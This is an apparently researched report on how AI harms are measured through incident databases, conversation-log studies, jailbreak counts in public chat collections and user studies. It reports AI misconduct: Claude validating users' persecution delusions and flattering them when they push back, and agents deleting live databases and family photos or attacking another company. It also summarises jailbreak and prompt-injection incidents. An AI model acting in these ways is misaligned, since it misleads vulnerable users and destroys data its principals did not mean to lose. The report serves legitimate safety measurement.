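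According to MIT, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. Agreement with experts is reassuring only to the extent that experts agree among themselves, and Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between human annotators but did not remove it. MIT still advises treating trends in the data as indicative and checking them by other means.

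Errors of this sort matter more for small categories than for large ones. If the true numbers were 560 unintentional and 416 intentional incidents, and the model mislabelled 10% of each, 56 incidents would move one way and 42 the other, so each total would change by only 14. The effect can be much larger in a small category. The database page shows 283 incidents under MIT's malicious actors heading, of which 193 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 84 are disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. If each incident has one label, that leaves six for the remaining category, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. If the model wrongly put 1% of all other incidents into that category, it would add about ten, and most of the category would be mistakes.

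A model and an expert who read the same news story will make the same mistake if the story is wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 reports about agents with the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Most of the corrections would not change whether an incident counts as intentional, so such errors matter more for detailed comparisons between products than for the overall split between intentional and unintentional incidents.

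Severity scores are probably less reliable than intent labels. A story about a scam normally mentions the intent to deceive but may omit the victim's losses. A story published on the day of an accident can't describe the long-term injuries.

### Do people who cause harm need a jailbreak?

Most of the harm in the 416 intentional incidents seems to come from tools that did what their makers built them to do, such as copying a voice or putting a face into a video, rather than from people getting past safeguards. Fraud and scams make up a fifth of the 988 incidents that the database page classifies. Booth reports that since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

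The categories in the February to April 2026 roundup point the same way.

| Type of harm | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud | 22 |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 |
| Misuse of privacy, identity, voice or likeness | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 |
| False material in legal, policy and press documents | 10 |
| Chatbots and companions, including self-harm | 9 |
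| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 |
| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 |
| Agents and workflow software | 7 |
| Cybersecurity and adversarial use | 5 |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 |

Atherton separates the seven workflow failures, in which delegated work went wrong, from the five adversarial cases. The failures include a Claude agent that allegedly deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. The adversarial cases include a spam bot running on OpenAI's models and malicious add-ons that stole passwords from users of the agent OpenClaw. The only one of Atherton's summaries to mention a jailbreak is about someone who reportedly jailbroke Claude to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government.

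That is one jailbreak in 109 incidents. The batch is not a random sample, and even if it were, the true share could be as high as 5%. Atherton had been searching news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans for incidents that the database had missed, and found many advertisements with faked doctors and celebrities. A search of computer-security bulletins would have produced a different mix. MIT's categories don't give a total for jailbreaks either. Attacks on AI systems fall within a group of 76 privacy and security incidents that also includes ordinary leaks. If we count all 76 as attacks and add the six cyberattack and weapons cases, we get 8% of the 988. We would still miss a scammer who used a jailbreak to make a deepfake, because that incident would go under fraud.

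*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an older study from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used a system's ordinary capabilities without attacking it. They impersonated someone, ran fake accounts or mass-produced text, most often to influence opinion, make money or commit fraud. In one case, scammers posed as several of an employee's colleagues on a video call and stole $25 million.

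Marchal and colleagues also counted the tactics people used against AI systems themselves. They recorded 30 uses, 28 of them for research, including all four jailbreaks. The other two were a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data and an uncensored chatbot that someone made by repurposing an existing model. So the study found no case of anyone using a jailbreak to hurt people, although the researchers warned that jailbreaks might be happening without publicity.

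Wang and colleagues have newer figures, for agents only. They found 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's own decision led to the harm or to an attacker's success. The two largest groups hardly resemble each other:

| | Harm in the world | Researchers' demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| With no attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

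Part of the difference comes from what researchers look for, and part may come from what victims notice. The most common harm in real incidents was lost data, and people soon notice a missing database. More than half of the prompt injections that researchers demonstrated disclosed data, which can happen without the owner knowing. The labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the 72 real incidents, and its labels for whether there was an attacker matched theirs in 66. Six disagreements would not overturn the majority of 62 incidents without an attacker, but they could considerably change the count of ten with one.

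Incident reports can also miss jailbreaks. A news story about a deepfake seldom explains how its maker got it. According to Booth, the developer of the AI is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, so nobody can say whether the tool had safeguards to get past. Hoffmann cites an investigation of criminals who used dozens of prompting strategies to get commercial models to produce phishing emails, scam websites and malware. A person who receives one of those emails sees a scam but can't tell that it involved a jailbreak.

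The records therefore show only that public accounts of harm rarely mention a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are probably unnecessary for the largest categories of harm, since people can make fake nudes with apps designed for that purpose, and sometimes with mainstream products. After an update in December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok could make sexualised images of real women and children, and one estimate put the rate at 6,700 an hour. But we can learn little about malware from incident reports, because the people involved have good reason to hide their methods.

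### Harms that never reach a database

No incident database records how often people use each AI system, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. A company with many products will also have more entries than a company with one. For the same reason, we can't use a ratio of 560 to 416 to estimate the risk in an ordinary conversation or the chance that an attack succeeds.

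Much of what enters the databases depends on press interest. Hoffmann expects them to overrepresent incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate, such as the misuse of generative AI, and to underrepresent duller ones, such as Starbucks' schedules. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and the English-language press to be overrepresented. The Balkan search shows how much can be missing from other places. Several of the scams it found dated from 2024, and local fact-checkers or reporters had already written about them.

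Slow and widely spread harms don't fit the format, because an entry needs an event and a date. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. The editors could treat the scandal as one incident or as thousands. Hoffmann mentions harms that have no event at all, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, and companion chatbots damaging people's relationships with one another.

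Many victims do not know that an AI system played a part, or that it made a mistake. In the Arkansas case, people whose health had not changed had their hours of home care cut sharply. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm, which had miscalculated the care of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Without the lawsuit, the complaints would have been about a harsh decision, and no one would have recorded an AI incident. Similarly, a job applicant may not know that a screening tool wrongly rejected them, and someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may blame the illness for the harm.

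Other people know exactly what happened and keep it private. If a company compensates a customer on condition of silence, an editor may have no document to cite. Developers hold the fullest records of failures in their own systems, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse records that stay internal. Outsiders have to wait until the company publishes, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to report only the most serious cases to the authorities.

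### What the databases are good for

The people who run these databases largely accept the criticisms. Atherton and McGregor say theirs is strongest as a map of documented events, public claims and institutional responses, and weakest when people treat it as a complete census. Paeth and colleagues add that aviation and computer security have learned from incident reports despite missing facts. Even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because some facts cannot be recovered, for instance when a system's logs no longer exist.

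Such a map can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. One entry proves that a harm can happen outside a laboratory, and several similar ones give a regulator or developer reason to look for a common cause. Hoffmann argues that tracking helps people respond faster as new uses and kinds of attack appear. Simon Mylius, who developed the automatic classification at MIT, is working with the database on methods borrowed from disease surveillance, where doctors also spot outbreaks from incomplete and uneven reports.

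Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents in their catalogue as simulations, so that developers can check whether a new model repeats an old mistake before releasing it. For the Replit incident, they built a small software project whose tests ran on the live database, and a second version whose tests ran on a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their runs on the first version and in none of the 15 runs on the second.

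## Conversation logs: how often harm appears in everyday chats

Unlike incident databases, conversation logs include the chats in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can use them to calculate how often failures occur. Logs also contain failures that no user noticed. The companies that run the chatbots own most of these logs, so most published rates come from their own staff. The main exceptions are a few older public collections of chats.

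### How researchers turn chats into a rate

A company can't have people read millions of private conversations. OpenAI's few human reviewers can't get through all the disturbing messages they are supposed to check, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. So companies leave most of the reading to language models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic uses with its chatbot, Claude.

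Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a model summarize each one, leaving out names and other private details. It converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together. A model then reads examples from each group and gives the group a title, such as "Formulaic content generation for SEO". To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still reveals private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size.

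Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower for harms in real chats, because real chats are probably messier than invented ones and harms are harder to recognise than topics.

To measure how often a harm appears, researchers write a standard for it and have a model apply that standard to a sample of conversations. They check some of the model's labels against human ones. The rate is the share of sampled conversations that the model labels as harmful. Labelling errors can be systematic. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's separate ratings and found that the classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers flagged only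 31% of conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-plays on sensitive themes.

False alarms matter most when the harm is rare:

measured rate = (true rate × share of harmful chats caught) + (share of harmless chats × share wrongly flagged)

Suppose that 1 chat in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million chats, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 1 in 100, a hundred times too high. The classifier therefore can't be used to estimate the rate unless people check what it flags and correct the total.

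### Chats that could distort a person's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It uses Clio to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three ways a chat could undermine the user's own judgement. In *reality distortion*, the chat could lead the user to false beliefs. In *value judgement distortion*, the user leaves moral judgements to Claude. In *action distortion*, the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

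A smaller model first removed chats where none of this was likely to matter, such as purely technical ones. It also removed chats in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results come fairly close to a base rate for ordinary users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining chats from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these approximate rates, as shares of all the conversations:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
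|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | A user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude |

In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another group, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying. These users asked for agreement or instructions and got them without trying to get past a safeguard. Claude agreed excessively much more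 often than it made things up outright.

The risk is concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for both health and society, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all chats. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved no worse on any topic.

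Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because a single transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next. Where that potential was moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of what they now believed. Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me." The study found no such signs for value judgements.

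Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms inflate the figures. If Opus wrongly found action distortion in 1 of every 10,000 chats, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

The checks against human labels don't rule out errors of this size. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale, this measure counts a moderate chat labelled "severe" as agreement. If Opus rated one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those cases would make up more than half of the severe total. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant chats. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates, and it is safer to say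 that severe reality distortion occurs in something like one chat in a thousand.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would still involve severe reality distortion.

### Users liked these chats

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which sends the whole conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average.

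A developer who searched for harm among the thumbs-down chats would therefore tend to miss these chats. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. A rating covers the whole conversation, though, so some users may have liked a different part of it.

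Feedback can also influence training. Developers often use a *preference model*, which learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit distorting replies from Claude. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make distortion much more or less common, so at least on these prompts, the preference model neither reflected users' apparent preference for such replies nor counteracted it.

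In the rated chats, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics doesn't explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

The rise may have occurred because users became more willing to confide in Claude, or because more vulnerable people started to leave ratings. It could even be a side effect of better models. Suppose 5 of 100 rated chats are distorting and 40 are complaints about bad code. If a new model halves the complaints, 5 of 80 rated chats will be distorting, and the rate will rise from 5% to 6.3% with no change in how Claude treats vulnerable people. Anthropic deletes ordinary chats after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues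 couldn't check the trend in a random sample.

### Advice and flattery

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also examines excessive agreement, or *sycophancy*. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those chats, for example by agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" someone after hearing only one side. The rate was 25% in chats about relationships and 38% in chats about spirituality.

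The rate depends heavily on which chats are counted. Nine per cent of the 38,000 advice chats is about 3,400, or 1 in 190 of the 639,000. The risk is therefore 9% for someone who asks for advice and 1 in 190 in a typical chat. Neither figure conflicts with the much lower rates for severe distortion, since a reply can be too flattering without feeding a delusion.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back against its answer, and in 9% of the others. People pushed back most often about relationships. Attackers also persist after an answer they dislike, but these users were only arguing about their own lives, so persistence can evidently worsen a model's judgement even when the user doesn't intend it to.

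Anthropic used such exchanges to train newer models. In one test, each model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in the relationship chats. This is good evidence of improvement, but the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often the newer models are sycophantic in everyday chats. The grader in the main study was also a Claude model, and staff checked only a small part of its work by hand.

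### Shares of users and shares of conversations

OpenAI counts people as well as messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

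OpenAI published these percentages in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and methods were still changing.

OpenAI's 0.07% is close to the 0.076% of Claude chats in which Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of users who may be ill, however well ChatGPT answered them, while Sharma and colleagues' is a share of conversations and depends on what Claude said.

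Even for a single kind of failure, we can't convert a rate per conversation into a rate per user without knowing how the failures are spread among users. If every chat has the same 1 in 1,300 chance of failure and each user has 20 chats a week, 1.5% of users, or 1 in 65, are affected in a week. If the same number of failures instead happens to a few people who return to the same subject, and each of them has ten failed chats a week, only 1 user in 650 is affected. The second case is probably closer to the truth for severe distortion, since Anthropic found that these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance.

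OpenAI's table gives a hint of this spread:

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per affected user ÷ average messages per user)

The share of messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania is a seventh of the share of users who show them. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, an affected user sends about five such messages. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but also counted messages with implicit signs.

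None of these shares is a failure rate. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies in the three areas by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish the rate itself. It did publish test scores, such as 92% satisfactory replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. We can't apply the remaining 8% to the 560,000 people, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a representative sample would leave some doubt about what counts as a failure.

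### How common are jailbreaks in real traffic?

Sharma and colleagues removed malicious users, and OpenAI's three categories exclude attackers, so neither can be used to estimate how often people attack a chatbot. Researchers have mostly used public collections of chats to study this. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free, anonymous access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to share their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

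Zhao and colleagues used two automatic classifiers to look for toxic language in WildChat. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier was missing many cases. One classifier also sorted toxic messages by type and labelled 88.5% of users' toxic messages as sexual, so a high rate of "toxicity" in WildChat mostly reflects people wanting erotica.

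The rate also depends on who uses the service. The same classifier flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about the same size. Tamkin and colleagues found that LMSYS had more conversations that explicitly tested what models can and will do. A free, anonymous service probably attracts more people who want erotica than one with paid accounts, so neither collection gives a reliable rate for today's commercial chatbots.

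Zhao and colleagues also searched for seven well-known jailbreaks that people had copied from the internet. The jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times, so at most 0.9% of conversations contained one. At most 1,297 users, or 0.6%, had tried one. About half of the attempts produced a reply that a classifier flagged as toxic, though the rate ranged from 16% to 71% depending on the jailbreak. One jailbreak appeared 3,903 times but was used by only 211 people, an average of more than 18 times each.

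These counts are a minimum for WildChat because they leave out jailbreaks that users wrote or changed themselves. The 28% in Grosse and Ebert's survey is much higher, but it counts anyone who had *ever* tried a jailbreak, including people who merely reworded a refused request. If each person has had 500 conversations and 28% of people have tried once, only about 1 conversation in 1,800 contains an attempt. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how many of these people meant harm.

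Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used toxicity scores alone to label jailbreaks in 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. They labelled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, an unsuccessful one if only the user did, and normal otherwise. By this measure, 36,288 conversations (1.6%) were successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) were unsuccessful ones.

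Creo and colleagues ignore intent on purpose, because it is hard to measure and because they think that harm depends on the content. This is reasonable for a study of toxic content, but the labels can't separate attackers from ordinary users:

| What happens | Label it would probably get |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for a translation of an abusive message they have received, and gets it | Successful jailbreak |
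| Someone swears at the chatbot over a bad answer and gets a polite reply | Unsuccessful jailbreak |
| A criminal politely asks for a phishing email and gets it | Normal |

For the same reason, we can't call the share of "jailbreaks" that succeeded (33%) an attack success rate. In addition, about 3.5% of the conversations came from red-team events at two DEF CON hacker conferences, where organisers had invited people to attack the models. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how common even toxic language is in everyday traffic.

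The labels also weaken the study's main conclusion. Creo and colleagues compared the conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal chats. They infer that human attackers' sophistication has a practical limit. But if many of the "jailbreaks" are insults and erotica from ordinary users, we would expect them to resemble normal chats, and the few skilled attacks would barely affect the averages.

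In WildChat, the toxicity of the models' replies fell in June 2023, while that of users' messages stayed about the same. This finding doesn't depend on users' intent. Creo et al. and Zhao et al. both attribute the fall to updates of OpenAI's models, so developers can evidently reduce the rate of toxic replies without any change in what people ask for.

A better count would need separate labels for what the user tried and what the model did. *ToxicChat* (2023), a smaller collection from a public chatbot demonstration, partly does this. Human annotators judged 7.2% of users' opening messages toxic and labeled jailbreaks separately. *CourtGuard* (2026), which rechecked such labels, found that merging the user's attempt and the model's response into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict causes errors, especially when the model refuses a jailbreak, which should count as an attack but not as a model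 failure.

Companies could produce such counts for their current products, and they have information that outsiders lack. For example, Anthropic's safety staff can link Clio's results to individual accounts. They once found a spam operation in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A count based on single conversations would have missed this misuse because no single conversation broke the rules.

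### Harms that logs don't show

Conversation logs don't show what users do after a chat ends. If researchers had found the conversation of the man with bromide poisoning, they would have seen a question about chloride and an answer, but not the three months in which he ate sodium bromide. Anthropic's study of personal guidance has the same limit. Its researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

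False answers are hard to find if they look like good ones. A classifier can easily recognise "CONFIRMED" in reply to a delusion, but it needs information about the correct dose to recognise a wrong one. If the model that wrote the answer, or a closely related one, also grades it, the grader may make the same mistake.

Researchers also find mainly what they look for. Sharma and colleagues filtered out purely technical chats, so their rates can't include cases where a programmer copied insecure code from Claude into a company's website. Clio's groups can reveal problems that nobody had listed, but only if enough conversations are similar. Anthropic drops the minimum group size in safety investigations, yet Tamkin and colleagues still consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A failure that happens once in a billion chats, such as a model giving usable instructions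 for a chemical weapon, could be in the logs but not in any published rate.

These sources leave out many conversations. The Claude studies cover consumer accounts but not business customers, so they provide little evidence about medical or customer-service chatbots that companies build on the same model. WildChat excludes everyone who didn't want to share their chats.

People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. Both people with embarrassing medical questions and people who want to write malware have reason to do this. If a developer gets better at blocking attacks, some attackers will probably switch to these models, and the rate of attacks in the developer's logs will fall by more than the total number of attacks.

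## User studies, public audits and complaints

Logs stop when a chat ends, so they don't show whether people understood the answer, acted on it or came to harm. To find out, researchers can observe or question people in controlled studies, follow the tests that users organise among themselves, or read complaints.

### Medical advice that works until a person asks for it

Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to one of three language models and let the rest use any source they liked. When the models received the descriptions directly, they identified the correct condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%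 of cases, no better than the people using other sources. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as evidence that most tests start too late, after someone has put the problem into clear words.

A person who relies on a chatbot gets the right answer only if three things go well:

chance of a right answer = chance that the user supplies the key facts × chance that the model then names the condition × chance that the user accepts it

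Suppose, using made-up numbers, that these chances are 60%, 95% and 60%. The user will then be right 34% of the time. A benchmark that gives the model a complete case measures only the 95%, and raising that to 100% would raise the overall figure only to 36%. The formula leaves out people who would have been right without help. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that mostly improves the step that already worked well.

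A jailbreak test wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the failure appears only in what the person decides. These users asked for nothing forbidden, and a grader might not find a vague answer to a vague question unsafe.

Hua and colleagues studied the first step in July 2026, using models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one scripted case, the patient first mentions vomiting and possible food poisoning, then says in later messages that they have diabetes, have skipped insulin and are breathing strangely, which together suggest a dangerous complication. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Across four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the first replies gave such advice.

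This small demonstration used scripts instead of patients, and Hua and colleagues point out that some early advice is reasonable. The models also corrected a dangerous plan in 8 of the 9 conversations where the patient stated one, but a sick person may stop reading before the correction. The models were most careful when the opening message mentioned chest pain and less careful when the problem sounded harmless. Hua and colleagues also cite a study in which ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice in borderline cases when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. A reassuring family can therefore mislead a model without meaning to, much as an attacker might do on purpose with false context.

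In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues entered complete symptom descriptions written by real patients into ChatGPT and into Ada, a symptom-checking app, so that study participants did not have to enter symptoms themselves. They then showed each of 600 German residents one result. Before and after seeing it, participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after the problem themselves.

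| Share of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all cases | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| ChatGPT, cases suited to self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Ada, all cases | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Ada, cases suited to self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% |

After reading ChatGPT's reply, 13% of people chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care. This shift towards caution may be a benefit that the flat overall score hides, because an unnecessary visit to the doctor is usually less serious than a missed emergency. Correct choices in emergencies rose from 68% to 91% with ChatGPT, but these percentages are based on about 22 people and the change could be due to chance. ChatGPT also had less room to improve people's answers than in Bean and colleagues' naming task. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review, found that language models chose the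 right level of care 58% to 70% of the time on average, and laypeople 47% to 62%.

Doctors can have the same difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it didn't clearly beat the AI alone. Bean and colleagues' finding of no benefit at all is worse than the usual result, but people using a model often do worse than the model alone.

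### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Some harms build up over weeks, even though each reply may look harmless. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a *steering vector* to make five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. A steering vector is a set of numbers, which they added to the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtracted to make it avoid one. They assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups can't be explained by lonely people choosing a friendlier chatbot.

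| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health | No detectable difference |

In the first session, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, although people felt sadder at parting. Developers often train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth appeals most. Kirk and colleagues argue that these reactions overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

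These average effects are modest, and feeling sad when a conversation ends is not necessarily harmful. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned about the 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The estimate rose to one in every 11 when they compared warm chatbots used for emotional conversations with cold ones used for political conversations. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but the researchers did not diagnose anyone.

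The effects of heavy chatbot use are harder to study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation, but let them decide how long to talk. Heavier users ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. The coefficient for dependence was 0.10 on a five-point scale. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that changes over the month could have had other causes, such as holidays.

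### When users run the tests

Controlled studies measure harms that researchers have already thought of. Users sometimes discover other harms and investigate them together. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) divides this practice into four phases: someone notices a problem during normal use, they tell other people, the group proposes and tests explanations, and in the best case the company fixes the fault.

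In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had trouble with a colleague's darker skin. Twitter's automatic preview cropped out the colleague and kept the lighter-skinned user, even after the user flipped the picture. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the algorithm preferred his red tie, so a user swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tested cartoon characters, different backgrounds and dogs. Twitter had tested the feature for bias before release, but after the press covered the story, it promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control.

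People found the fault by accident and then searched for it deliberately, so such audits don't fit neatly into either ordinary use or deliberate attack. Shen and colleagues argue that the audits' strength comes from the variety of participants, who bring experiences that a company's testers may lack. In another case, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning system but learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

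Public attention doesn't match the strength of the evidence. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. The accusation led to many lawsuits and wide publicity but was never proven. Guests on Booking.com showed that the site wouldn't give a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10 however badly they rated it, but this got little attention. (Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.) Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp case got more attention because the business owners had more at stake and, unlike the hotel guests, had a forum where they could compare experiences. The researchers found their 15 cases through news and social media, so their sample leaves out audits that nobody noticed.

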